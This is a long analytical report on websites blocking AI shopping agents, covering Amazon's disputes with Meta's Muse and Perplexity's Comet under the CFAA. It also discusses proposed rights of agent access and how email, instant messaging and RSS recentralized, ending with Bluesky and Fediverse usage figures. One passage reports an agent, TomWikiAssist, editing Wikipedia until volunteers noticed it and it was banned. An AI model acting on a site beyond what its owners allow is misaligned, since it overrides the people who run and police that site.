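Amazon's dispute with Meta shows that a platform can block even a large assistant. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon.com from Muse entirely, and blocked the assistant on 20 September, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Meta had refused to withdraw the agent (Kitson, 2026, *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*). Shoppers who try to use Muse on Amazon now get an automatic message describing the access as unauthorised.

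Amazon couldn't have used robots.txt to block Meta's Muse, because the file can only list programs by name and Muse gave no name of its own. Manic's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) explains that Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use instead. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Amazon used robots.txt against two OpenAI programs, one of which fetches pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question. Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents as well, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

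By October the blocks had spread beyond shops. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents*, summarises reporting by The Verge that JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab keep agents out of customer accounts, and that users had run into new blocks at Cars.com and Amtrak. Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data licence (Neely, 2026). In late November, American Express told customers that agents signing in with their credentials might no longer be able to connect, according to Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026).

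Banks have a better case than shops for refusing agents access, because a customer can usually return a mistaken purchase but may never recover a mistaken transfer. In October, JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, objected to agents that move money by using a customer's shared login and reading the screen. He warned that customers who share their credentials could be liable for the consequences. These risks are a reason to oppose shared passwords more than agents, since a bank could issue an agent its own limited credential and cancel it if something goes wrong.

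Some sites block agents by accident. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, notes that sites may mistake agents for scrapers, programs that copy pages in bulk. Muse ran into checks for scrapers at Walmart, one of Meta's partners. Walmart said it hadn't designed them to stop assistants, according to InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Parvez's article. The same summary reports that Delta has no booking connection for outside agents but hasn't confirmed blocking any on purpose. The Verge lists Delta among the airlines and shops that refuse agents, but this may be another accident. Signed identification would help most in cases like Walmart's, where both companies want the agent to get through but a security filter blocks it.

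Meta responded to the blocks by arguing that a site that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer using it. This is true if the customer won't come back in person. For now, most Amazon customers can open the app and buy what they want themselves, so Amazon loses little by blocking agents.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon has had less success in court. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that it did not want Perplexity's agents in its store. Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a name that Amazon could use to recognise and block it. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported that Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud.

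The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California statute. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon had to show under the federal law that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization or beyond what was authorized, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

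At first the argument was about authorization, because customers had let the Assistant into their accounts and Amazon had not. An earlier case, Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), favoured Amazon. In that case the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered a company that had used Facebook accounts with their owners' consent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that, under the resulting rule, a platform may revoke a third party's access even where users shared their passwords, and a company that carries on after a cease-and-desist letter breaks the law. On 9 March 2026 the district court found that Amazon would probably win and issued a preliminary injunction, which barred the Assistant from customers' accounts while the case went on.

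The order was due to take effect on 17 March, but the Ninth Circuit put it on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, backed Perplexity. Riley (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* that one judge at the June hearing worried about the unintended consequences of applying a decades-old fraud law to AI.

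On 4 August the appeals court lifted the injunction. It concluded that it was the user who had accessed Amazon's computers, and did not settle whose permission counts.

The reasoning depends on how Comet works. When a user asks for a kettle, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on her computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers. A model there chooses the next step and sends back instructions, such as which button to press. Her browser carries them out, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

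The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person. The Assistant, however advanced, is a tool, so it can't be what accessed Amazon in the statute's sense. Perplexity, as a company, does count as a person in law, but the court cleared it because of the route the traffic took. The court distinguished Perplexity from Power Ventures, whose own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook, and drew on Meta v. BrandTotal, a case about a browser extension that collected data already sent to the user's computer. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) places the decision in a line of cases that includes Van Buren v. United States (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that someone who is allowed to see certain information doesn't commit this crime by looking at it for an improper purpose.

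The judges also worried that if using an agent against a site's wishes counted as hacking, as Amazon argued, ordinary shoppers might be criminals. Courts interpret unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. The judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and said the ban "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

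Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August decision. On 10 September the court left it in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The decision concerns only how likely Amazon was to win on the evidence so far. The case has gone back to the district court, and the underlying dispute was still unresolved in November.

### If the agent runs in the cloud

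The route traffic takes is a questionable guide to who is responsible for the access. Amazon's lawyer argued that the user can't be acting alone, because the shopping stops if the connection to Perplexity is cut. Educated Guesswork replies that Perplexity could ship a smaller model that runs on the user's own machine without any such connection, and Amazon would still object. It also gives the opposite example, in which a vendor sends commands through a customer's browser that have nothing to do with her request. The traffic would still come from her computer, but most engineers would say that the vendor was accessing the site.

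An agent in the cloud uses a browser on its maker's computers. OpenAI's dots run this way, so they can keep working when the user's laptop is shut. But Perplexity was saved by the fact that its agent's browser ran on the user's own computer, which isn't true of a cloud agent.

| Design | Computer that contacts the shop | Position under the CFAA after August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Browser and model both on the user's machine | The user's | The user accesses the site |
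| Browser on the user's machine, model on the maker's servers (Comet) | The user's | The user accesses the site, on the facts the court saw |
| Browser and model on the maker's servers | The maker's | Open, and closer to Power Ventures |
| Maker sends its own commands through the user's browser | The user's | Open, since the maker's control may count against it |

Cooley expects agents that don't route their traffic through the user's computer to carry more risk, but a court could still side with them. The law professor Eric Goldman cites the Cablevision case in comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). Cablevision's customers recorded television programmes on machines that the company ran, and the court held that the customer who pressed the button made the copy. That was a copyright case, but by the same logic a shopper who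 tells a cloud agent to buy a kettle is the one visiting the shop. If the courts reject this reasoning, the law will treat a cloud agent differently from one on the customer's own device, even when both do the same thing for the same customer. Companies will then have a reason to keep agents on people's devices.

### What platforms can still do

The ruling means Amazon probably can't use this statute to stop Comet. But the ruling doesn't oblige Amazon to serve Comet's users, and Amazon blocked Muse only ten days after losing its last appeal on the injunction.

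Contract is a platform's most obvious tool for restricting access. In a footnote, the court said that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. In hiQ v. LinkedIn, the Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that copying public profiles wasn't hacking, but LinkedIn then won on its user agreement. Ropes & Gray note that the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. However, a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Pattison and colleagues cite Meta v. Bright Data (2024), which allowed scraping by a company that wasn't logged in. That ruling usually wouldn't cover a shopping agent, which has to log in to order.

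By making the user responsible, the court also made her the natural target for Amazon. Amazon is unlikely to sue her over the purchase of a kettle, but it can close her account, and she would then lose her order history and paid membership. An executive at X has already threatened to ban users who experiment with automated access.

Platforms can also try trespass to chattels, a claim for interference with someone's property. eBay won an injunction on this basis in 2000 against Bidder's Edge, a company whose program produced about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. But in Intel v. Hamidi (2003), California's highest court rejected the claim against a man who had sent mass emails to Intel's staff, because the emails hadn't damaged or impaired Intel's servers. A platform would have to show that agents do real harm to its systems, and one customer's agent will rarely do that.

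### Competition law and WhatsApp

None of this gives an agent a right to access a platform. US competition law offers little help, because the Supreme Court held in Verizon v. Trinko (2004) that companies generally have no duty to aid their competitors. Senator Mark Warner released a draft bill on access for AI agents, the AI AGENT Act, in June 2026.

The European Commission has gone further in a case about Meta. In October 2025, Meta changed its terms for connecting software to WhatsApp. From 15 January 2026, companies whose main product is an AI assistant could no longer offer it there, although a shop could still use AI to answer its customers. Meta's own assistant stayed in the app. On 4 December 2025, the Commission opened an investigation into whether Meta was abusing a dominant position, and in February 2026 it told Meta that it intended to order temporary access for rivals while the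 case continued. In March, Meta offered to admit them in Europe for twelve months for a fee, which made the fee as much an issue in the case as the ban. The Commission said it would assess how the offer affected the case.

Competition law can therefore give an outsider access that the platform's contract does not. But it applies only to firms with a dominant position, and a high enough fee can keep outsiders out as effectively as a ban. Meta asks Amazon to admit Muse because customers chose it, while Meta's own WhatsApp terms exclude assistants that WhatsApp users might choose.

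### A right to send an agent

Pattison and colleagues want a general answer in place of these separate disputes. They propose three principles.

- Delegation. Someone who is entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent that she has authorised.
- Transparency. Platforms should disclose which agents they admit or block and why, and agents should identify themselves and their principals.
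- Proportional restriction. A platform may restrict agents only to prevent concrete harm, and only by the least restrictive means that work.

They compare the agent to a browser. A shop doesn't get to choose which browser its customers use, and a customer keeps her right to be there whichever one she picks. They accept that a platform may stop her from lending her account to a friend, since the friend might otherwise have paid for one. An agent, they argue, gains nothing for itself and was never a potential customer. That is true of the software, but the company behind it can gain. Meta, for example, plans to charge a fee on Muse's sales. The browser comparison works better for an agent that the user runs herself.

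One objection the paper considers is that agents are expensive to serve. It reports platforms' claims that an agent answering a single question can cause 20 times the traffic of a human user. Under the paper's third principle, a site may limit or charge for this traffic, but it can't ban every agent if a cap on requests would protect its servers. Another objection is that companies gathering training data will pose as customers' agents. The paper cites an estimate that such scrapers, at their peak in 2025, produced 32 times as much traffic as agents acting for users. It proposes that agents identify themselves, with a rule that an agent exceeds its principal's request if it also collects data for its maker. That rule would be hard to police, because the site can't see what happens to a page after the agent has read it.

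Pattison and colleagues are less convincing on advertising. They argue that because the law lets people use ad blockers, lost advertising is probably not a good enough reason to ban agents. But a site may lawfully refuse to show its articles to someone who uses an ad blocker, and many do. The comparison shows only that users should be free to try using agents, which doesn't oblige a site to serve them. A duty to serve would be new, and they say openly that they want to change the law on this point. If they succeed, shops that depend on advertising will need another source of income, such as the licences and small payments from agents that they suggest.

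The paper does allow bans where agents would spoil a place made for people, such as a support group. In March 2026, an agent called TomWikiAssist began to edit and create Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia banned it after volunteers noticed it and it identified itself as an AI. The paper considers the ban proportionate because, although one such agent is a nuisance, several hundred could overwhelm the volunteers who check new pages. It also acknowledges that agents remain open to fraud and manipulation, and that people with better agents may get better deals, but it offers only partial remedies for either problem.

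The principles would work fairly well for judging the autumn's blocks. JPMorgan's objection to shared passwords is based on a concrete harm, though the bank would have to offer customers a safer way to use an agent. eBay's ban on orders without human review would be easier to defend than Amazon's exclusion of Muse, since customers can catch many mistakes when they confirm an order and can still let their agents do the searching. The principles are weakest when a platform has mixed reasons, as Amazon probably does, because somebody would have to decide which reason was the real one.

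### Access and a web of agents

If agents won all of these disputes, the researcher travelling to Lisbon and Porto could send her assistant to any airline, any hotel platform and the Porto guesthouse's own website. The guesthouse would also benefit, provided her assistant found it, because it could take her booking through its ordinary web form without needing an agent card or paying a platform commission.

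But the assistant would still be limited to each site's forms. If the hotel's form has a box for the arrival date but none for the time, the same mistake about her first night can happen. In Rothschild and colleagues' terms, this kind of access makes dealings between agents and businesses less restricted but leaves them scripted. The assistant can deal with a service agent only if the hotel builds one and lets outsiders talk to it, and no court ruling about browsers will make the hotel do that.

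Unwanted access may still push businesses in that direction, because a site that can't keep agents out cheaply has a reason to offer them an official interface where it can set limits and charge. Yelp does this with its data licence, and WebMCP would let a page do it with its functions. Marro and Torr hope for something like this. They ask sites to publish descriptions that agents can read, and they want agents to respect the billing, rate limits and contracts that human developers accept. An assistant that follows this advice has to stay off any site whose contract bars agents.

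## How email, instant messaging and RSS came to depend on a few companies

Even if every shop and hotel published an interface that any agent could use, a few companies could still end up running most of the network. Email, instant messaging and RSS (a format in which websites list their new articles for other software to fetch) all began with open protocols but came to depend on a few large firms, each for a different reason.

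Recentralization happens when an open network comes to depend on a few operators even though its protocol stays open. Anyone starting a new service can still write software that follows the protocol, but needs the goodwill of a few companies to reach most users. This differs from a closed protocol, whose owner prevents outsiders from building compatible software by keeping the rules secret or forbidding their use, and from an abandoned protocol, which anyone can build on but almost nobody still uses.

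*Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (Nottingham, 2023, RFC 9518) calls an internet function centralized when one party or a small group can observe it, control it or profit from it to the exclusion of others. This is different from having a single point of failure. A company may run a service from fifty data centres, so that no broken cable can stop it, and still alone decide who may use it.

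Some centralization is unavoidable. Each domain name has to lead to the same place for everyone, so somebody must keep the master list. Two parties who have never been in contact also usually need a third to find each other. Engineers call this the rendezvous problem, and for agents it is the problem of discovery. Efforts to decentralize one part of a system often move control to another part. For example, the web let anyone publish, and then a few very large websites came to dominate social networking and shopping.

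Nottingham argues that open standards are necessary but not sufficient to prevent dependence on a few companies, because nobody has to adopt a standard and the causes are mostly commercial. Engineers can still make it easier to switch providers by writing standards complete enough that products are useful without private extensions. They can also limit what intermediaries see. For example, network operators could once read and alter web pages in transit, but encryption has mostly stopped this.

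### Email and the cost of abuse

Sending an email costs almost nothing, and the original protocol let any server deliver mail to any other without proving whom it was sending for. Spammers took advantage of both. Filters that read the text catch only some spam, so mail providers also began to judge senders by their record, such as how often people had complained about their mail. A sender's reputation is useful only if the receiver knows who the sender is. Three standards help with this, all of which use records that a domain's owner publishes:

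- SPF lists the servers that may send mail for the domain.
- DKIM adds a signature to each message, which the receiver checks against a key that the domain publishes.
- DMARC tells receivers what to do with a message when neither check confirms the domain in its "From" line.

A spammer can set up all three for a new domain, so they don't show that anyone wants the mail. Each provider keeps its own records of reputation and applies its own rules, and a large provider's rules matter far more to senders than a small one's. Suppose a newsletter has 10,000 subscribers, 4,000 of them at Gmail and 20 at a small provider. The publisher may not notice if the small provider rejects the newsletter, since that loses only 0.2% of its readers, but a rejection by Gmail loses 40%, so the publisher has a strong reason to do what Gmail asks.

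Google used this power openly in February 2024, when it and Yahoo introduced similar rules for senders. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require SPF or DKIM from every sender, and SPF, DKIM and DMARC from bulk senders, meaning those who send close to 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. A domain that reaches this volume once is permanently classed as a bulk sender, according to the *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. Marketing mail must let people unsubscribe with one click, and senders should keep the share of messages reported as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. For a theatre that writes to 6,000 Gmail users, 18 complaints in a day would reach the upper limit. A bulk sender above that limit can't get Google's help with delivery problems until its rate has stayed below it for seven consecutive days. In November 2025 Google began to enforce the rules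 more strictly, including by permanently rejecting messages.

These rules cost nothing to license and make it harder to forge a sender's address, so most users probably benefit. But no standards body adopted them, and small operators had no vote. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, Berezin's analysis of the mail records of the million most popular domains, shows that the number of domains with a DMARC record jumped after the 2024 rules. The two companies could make hundreds of thousands of domain owners act, but many of the owners did only the minimum. Google requires only that the record exist, and in July 2026 the owners of just 46.9% of the 458,467 domains with a record asked receivers to quarantine or reject all mail that failed the check. The most common record requests no action from receivers.

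Running a mail server has become a job for specialists. One of Berezin's readers, who runs two servers for family members, commented that Gmail usually marks mail from them as spam and that Hotmail claims to have them on a block list. Many organisations avoid such trouble by paying Google or Microsoft to handle their mail. *Heads in the Clouds* (2021) points out that universities that do this also let those companies decide which messages reach their staff and students.

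Researchers measure this concentration by looking up each domain's MX record, which names the server that receives its mail. The name can be misleading, because a company may call the server mail.example.com even though Google runs it. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021) therefore also checked how the server identified itself when contacted. Berezin relies on the names, which makes self-hosting look more common than it is. DNS Archive's *State of Email DNS 2026* (2026) covers domains of every kind, including millions of tiny ones.

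| Source | Domains counted | Date | Google | Microsoft | Own server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 93,538 that stayed popular from 2017 to 2021 | June 2017 | 26.2% | 7.9% | 11.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | The same domains | June 2021 | 28.5% | 10.8% | 7.9% |
| Berezin | About 659,000 popular domains | July 2026 | 21.8% | 16.8% | 22.4% |
| DNS Archive | 30.3 million of all kinds | 2026 | 12.0% | 9.6% | Not given |

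The rows from different sources don't form one trend, but every source that looks back in time shows a change in the same direction. In Berezin's data, 44.6% of domains had their own server in 2016, twice the share now. The figures count domains, and Gmail.com is a single domain with more than a billion users, so the two companies' share of mailboxes must be much higher than their share of domains.

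Even mail between two other companies may pass through a large provider's servers. In *Understanding and Characterizing Intermediate Paths of Email Delivery*, Li, Lu and colleagues traced 105 million emails from 2024 that had passed through at least one server between the sender's device and the server that made the final delivery. Microsoft handled about 70% of them at some point. All the emails came from one Chinese mail company's records, so the mix may be unusual. The 70% also includes many emails for which Microsoft was the sender's own provider.

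Email still kept much of its openness. A person with an account at a tiny provider can write to anyone at Gmail without either of them joining the other's service. A firm that owns its domain can leave Google and keep its addresses by changing its MX record, which sends new mail to the new provider. WhatsApp users have no comparable way to write to people on other services or to switch providers and keep their address.

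### Instant messaging and the speed of change

XMPP is a chat protocol that works much like email. Users have addresses such as anna@example.org, and their servers pass messages to each other. Google built its chat service, Google Talk, on XMPP in 2005, and in early 2006 it let its users chat with people on other companies' servers. This made small XMPP servers much more useful, because their users could now reach everyone with a Gmail account.

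In May 2013 Google announced a replacement, Hangouts, that didn't connect to outside servers. As Google's users moved over, people on other servers could no longer message them, although XMPP itself was as open as before. That month Google's chief executive, Larry Page, complained that Microsoft had connected its mail service to Google's chat without offering the same in return. Katz and Shapiro's theory describes this situation, in which the large network gives more by connecting than it gets. Nottingham uses XMPP to show that federation is voluntary, since many of the largest services built on the protocol never let their users talk to anyone outside.

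Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal, made the best-known argument that this was bound to happen. In *The ecosystem is moving* (2016), he argues that nobody can build a competitive federated messenger any more, because users constantly expect new features and a federated protocol can hardly change. With one software update, WhatsApp gave more than a billion people end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. Email still doesn't have it, because thousands of providers and app makers would all have to add it.

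XMPP allows extensions, but Marlinspike considers them of little use unless everyone adopts them. If Anna's app supports video and Ben's doesn't, Anna can't call Ben, and she may not know why. Users of open systems still gather at one large provider. When Marlinspike ran a private mail server, almost every message seemed to have Gmail at the other end, so Google still saw most of the correspondence. Marlinspike thinks phone numbers give users the freedom to leave. A messaging app can find a user's friends in her address book, so moving to a new app is easier than changing an email address.

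The developers of Matrix, a newer open protocol for federated chat, accept much of this. Building the same features took them about six times as long with Matrix as with their earlier centralized chat systems. In early 2020, about 35% of the active users they could see were on the server that the project itself runs. But they reject the claim about phone numbers, because someone who leaves WhatsApp has to persuade all her friends to install another app. On Matrix she could change servers or apps and still write to the same people. They also planned to let users move their accounts between servers, which would make the project's own server less important. A talk published by CCC (2022), a German hackers' association, adds that the web has changed quickly without a central owner.

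Open protocols have a mixed record on how quickly they change. In 2014 many operators of XMPP servers agreed to require encryption on the links between their servers, but Google's ageing chat servers couldn't comply. A new version of HTTP, the protocol for fetching web pages, came out in 2015, before Marlinspike wrote that HTTP had been stuck at its 1997 version. The new version was based on one that Google had already tried out between its browser and its websites, and much of the web soon used it.

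Email is now getting encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and *They Will See Johnny's Message* (2026) tracked its spread. Within two weeks in September, one hosting company, Strato, accounted for 97% of the net increase in domains supporting it for mail sent from a user's app to the server. An open protocol can therefore change fast when a few large operators adopt an update for all their customers. This weakens the claim that federated systems stand still, but it also means they change fastest after they have recentralized.

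### What the duty to connect has done at WhatsApp

The EU is trying to reopen messaging by law. Its Digital Markets Act requires messaging services run by companies designated as gatekeepers to connect with other apps on request, free of charge. According to BEREC (2025), the body of European telecoms regulators, the duty has applied to WhatsApp since 7 March 2024 and to Facebook Messenger since 6 September 2024. The European Commission says the duty extends to group chats within two years of a company's designation and to calls within four.

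The first connections came in late 2025. Meta's *Messaging Interoperability* (2025) named two partners, BirdyChat and Haiket. Computing's *WhatsApp announces interoperability with other messaging apps thanks to DMA* describes BirdyChat as an app for work and Haiket as a voice app. Meta had said it would add group chats once its partners were ready, and it did so in December 2026, more than three years after its designation. *WhatsApp users in Europe can now join group chats from another app* (Stan, 2026) reports that only BirdyChat, now called Balsio, supports them so far, and that Meta still hasn't named any other partners.

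Few apps have joined, and the reasons aren't technical, since the company behind the main Matrix app had a working link to WhatsApp in early 2024. An app has to accept Meta's terms and pass its onboarding process, and companies that compete on privacy have little wish to connect to a Meta service. Users also have to want the connection. The magazine of the Swiss retailer Digitec points out that WhatsApp turns third-party chats off by default, so a BirdyChat user has to ask each friend to turn them on in the settings. Most Europeans already have WhatsApp, so it is easier for the BirdyChat user to install it too. After almost three years, the duty has shown that a closed messenger can connect to outside apps and keep its encryption, but it has barely changed which apps people use to send messages.

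### RSS, podcasts and the reader application

RSS needs no agreement between companies. A website publishes a feed, which is a file listing its latest articles, and a reader app checks the feeds a user has chosen. Google Reader, launched in 2005, did this for free and kept track of what each user had read across devices. Makers of other reader apps found it hard to compete, and many used Google's service to synchronise their own apps. As a result, much of the world's feed reading came to run through Google.

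Google Reader had made RSS convenient for many people, and Google could remove that convenience without changing the format. It closed Reader on 1 July 2013, citing declining use. Feeds kept working, and users could move their subscription lists to another reader. One competitor, Feedly, reported half a million new users within two days of the announcement. But many people were already getting their news from Facebook and Twitter, where a company chooses what appears first, and feeds never regained a mass audience.

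Podcasts, which are RSS feeds with links to audio files, did much better. When Apple added podcasts to iTunes in 2005, it built a directory of feed addresses and left the audio with the publishers. Any other app can fetch the same feeds. A publisher who changes hosting companies can keep her listeners by redirecting the old feed address to the new one. When Apple removed most of Alex Jones's shows from its directory in 2018, listeners could still add them in many apps by entering the feed address.

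Money probably explains the difference. A podcast's advertisements are part of the recording, so the publisher earns the same whichever app people use. A feed reader shows an article without the website's advertisements, so many publishers put only the first lines in their feeds to get readers to visit the site. Apple made its money from devices, so it didn't need a share of each show's revenue. Its free app accounted for most podcast listening for about a decade, much as Google Reader dominated feeds, but Apple had a reason to keep its app going because podcasts made its devices more useful.

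Podcasting could lose this openness too. In 2020 Spotify paid to make Joe Rogan's podcast, one of the most popular in the world, exclusive to its app, though the show returned to other apps under a new contract in 2024. Many people now watch podcasts on YouTube, which hosts the videos itself. If most of the audience moves there, publishers will depend on YouTube's ranking and advertising terms even if they keep their RSS feeds.

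### How far the comparison with agents holds

Some of the infrastructure for agents is already concentrated. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to contact 179 MCP servers listed in two public registries. Only 76 answered, and 65 of those (85.5%) were behind one network company, Cloudflare. Economists measure concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' shares, which gives 1 for a monopoly. The result here was 0.736, and anything above 0.25 counts as high.

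The sample exaggerates this somewhat, because 56 of its 76 servers came from Smithery, a registry that also hosts the servers it lists, all under its own domain. If Cloudflare carries all of those, it carries only 9 of the other 20. A host's choices can also become rules for the servers it hosts. Smithery puts a login in front of its servers, and 53 of the 56 required one, compared with 10 of the other 20. Developers also can't take an address under Smithery's domain to another host, just as Gmail users can't take their addresses to another provider.

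Spam changed email, and it could have a stronger effect on agents. A server needs almost no computation to process a spam email, but a language model has to read a false enquiry to a caterer's agent and perhaps work out a quotation. Small businesses would have good reason to let a large company filter their enquiries, and that company would then decide which assistants can reach them.

Agents can use deposits to deter spam more easily than email could, because their dealings already involve money. Suppose a spammer makes one sale worth 20 for every 10,000 messages. If messages are free, the spammer profits. If each recipient asks for a deposit of 0.01 and keeps it when the enquiry is spam, the 10,000 messages cost 100 and the spammer loses 80. An honest customer gets the deposit back or has it taken off the bill. Small charges failed for email partly because people expected it to be free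 and had no convenient way to pay. Agents that can already pay for a hotel room could also pay a deposit, but everyone would then depend on whoever runs the payment system as well.

Slow change should be less of a problem for agents than it was for messengers, because agents can translate between formats, so a caterer with last year's software can stay reachable. But translation can't add a feature that the other side lacks. If a bank requires cryptographic proof that a customer approved a payment, her assistant must be able to produce it. Everyone therefore still has to adopt the features that matter most for safety, and these may spread as they do in email, when a few large hosts switch them on.

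Agents also depend less than messengers on reaching particular people. Someone who leaves WhatsApp loses contact with her friends unless they switch too. To book a guesthouse, she needs to reach only that guesthouse, which can list itself in several directories at once. If a large agent network cut its links to outsiders, as Google's chat did, people would lose fewer contacts they couldn't replace.

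The assistant is in much the same position as Google Reader, because people use it to see what others publish. Agents are more like podcasts in one way, because the Porto guesthouse earns its money from the room and can be paid whichever assistant sends the guest, but only as long as fees like the one Meta plans stay small. Podcast listeners also mostly ask for a show by name, whereas a traveller who lets the assistant choose a guesthouse gives its operator more power than Apple ever had over podcasts.

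European regulators have already had to deal with Meta over both messages and agents. In June 2026 the European Commission (2026) ordered Meta to let rival AI assistants back into WhatsApp while its competition case continues, and Stan reports that Meta had five working days to do so. According to Tech Policy Press, the Commission's April review of the Digital Markets Act did not add generative AI to the services the law covers or extend the messaging duty to social media. If lawmakers ever create a duty to admit outside agents, experience with third-party chats suggests that the default setting will matter as much as the right of access. A guesthouse would gain little from a right to reach an assistant's users if each user first had to find and turn on a setting.

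## What the Fediverse and Bluesky show about demand for decentralized networks

Few people have connected outside apps to WhatsApp, but Meta never wanted them to, so this is weak evidence about whether people want an open network. The Fediverse and Bluesky, both Twitter-style social networks, are a better test because they let anyone run part of the service and had no older closed business to protect. Millions of people have joined them, but about 99% of Bluesky accounts are still hosted by the company that started it.

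### How the two designs work

The Fediverse consists of thousands of separately run servers that exchange posts through ActivityPub, a protocol that the World Wide Web Consortium standardized in 2018. Most of its users are on servers that run Mastodon, a free program that works much like Twitter.

ActivityPub delivers messages to particular addresses, as email does. Suppose Ben wants to follow Anna, whose account is on another server. His server sends a request to hers, which adds him to her list of followers. When Anna posts a photo, her server sends a copy to every server where she has a follower. Ben's server shows him the photo and sends any reply he writes back to Anna's server. Servers where nobody follows Anna don't receive the photo, so a small server is cheap to run. But two people reading the same conversation on different servers may see different replies, because each server shows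 only the ones it has a copy of.

Anna's server also holds her account, and *MurkySky* (2025) notes that the server's policies determine much of her experience. If she moves to another server, she can bring her followers but not her old posts. If the server shuts down without warning, she can lose both.

Bluesky began as a project at Twitter and is now an independent company. It built the AT Protocol, which splits a social network into parts that different organisations can run. Graber, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Bluesky and the AT Protocol*, describe the aim as having several providers for every part and making it easy to switch between them, without burdening users with the details. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, give a plain account of the parts. When Anna posts on Bluesky, the photo takes this route:

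1. Her app saves the post on her personal data server, which keeps everything she has posted or liked.
2. A relay collects new posts from all the data servers and publishes them as one public stream, called the firehose.
3. Labelers read the stream and tag posts, for example as spam. Feed generators read it and pick posts on some theme, such as astronomy.
4. An App View indexes the whole stream and sends Ben's app the posts, replies and labels it needs.

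Outsiders have been keen to build feeds. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) collected data on 97,719 of them in January 2026.

Anna's account has a permanent identifier, and a public directory lists which server holds her data. To change hosts, she copies her data to a new server and updates the directory. Her followers don't notice the move because they follow the identifier. *The Astrosky Ecosystem* (2026), a paper on a network for astronomers, points out that if the company turned against its users, they could move their data elsewhere and keep using a copy of the app.

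### Sign-ups and active users

| Network | Accounts | Active users |
|---|---|---|
| Mastodon | 8.1 million on 9,652 servers (*Fedivertex*, May 2025) | 2.5 million a month at the 2022 peak, under a million by 2025 |
| Bluesky | 48.0 million (bskycheck, 2 December 2026) | 1.43 million a day (bskycheck, December 2026); 10.4 million a month in the mobile app (Similarweb, June 2026) |
| Threads | No comparable count | 147 million a day (Similarweb, July 2026) |

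The Mastodon accounts come from *Fedivertex* (2025), a research dataset on the Fediverse. bskycheck's *Bluesky statistics* independently counts users from the firehose, Bluesky's public stream of activity, so it misses people who read without posting, liking or following. Similarweb, which estimates app use, includes them. Daring Fireball's *Bluesky’s Active User Base Is Shrinking* (2026) warns against relying on such estimates, but following a trend in one company's data is safer than comparing numbers from two companies.

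The number of registered accounts is a poor guide to actual use. In mid-November, bskycheck's *Bluesky this week* (2026) reported that 11.8% of a random sample of 42,692 Bluesky accounts had been active in the previous 30 days and 57.2% had never posted.

The Fediverse and Bluesky both grew in surges when people were unhappy with Twitter, now X. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, Mastodon went from about 300,000 monthly users to 2.5 million within weeks, then lost more than half of them. Bluesky surged after the US election of November 2024. *The Rise of Bluesky* (2025) found that the people who joined then were especially active and had stayed so beyond the first spike. That was true in April 2025, but it didn't last. The app averaged 22.1 million monthly users in the last quarter of 2024 and 10.7 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Similarweb figures in Slashdot's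 *Bluesky's Active User Base Shrinks 52% Over 18 Months*. Meanwhile, the number of accounts rose from 25.94 million at the end of 2024 to 41.41 million a year later, by the company's own count (Bluesky, 2026).

In the Swedish blog post *Bluesky tappar användare*, Anders_S (2026) considers the drop in active users natural. Everyone who signs up during a surge counts as active at first, but most never use the account, so the active count drops once sign-ups slow. That explains a fall in the months after a surge, but it explains less well why monthly use fell another 27% between June 2025 and June 2026. People who had tried Bluesky once in November 2024 had left the monthly count long before then, so some regular users must have left too. Anders_S adds that Bluesky's own servers lose accounts when people move to other hosts, but far too few have moved to affect these figures much.

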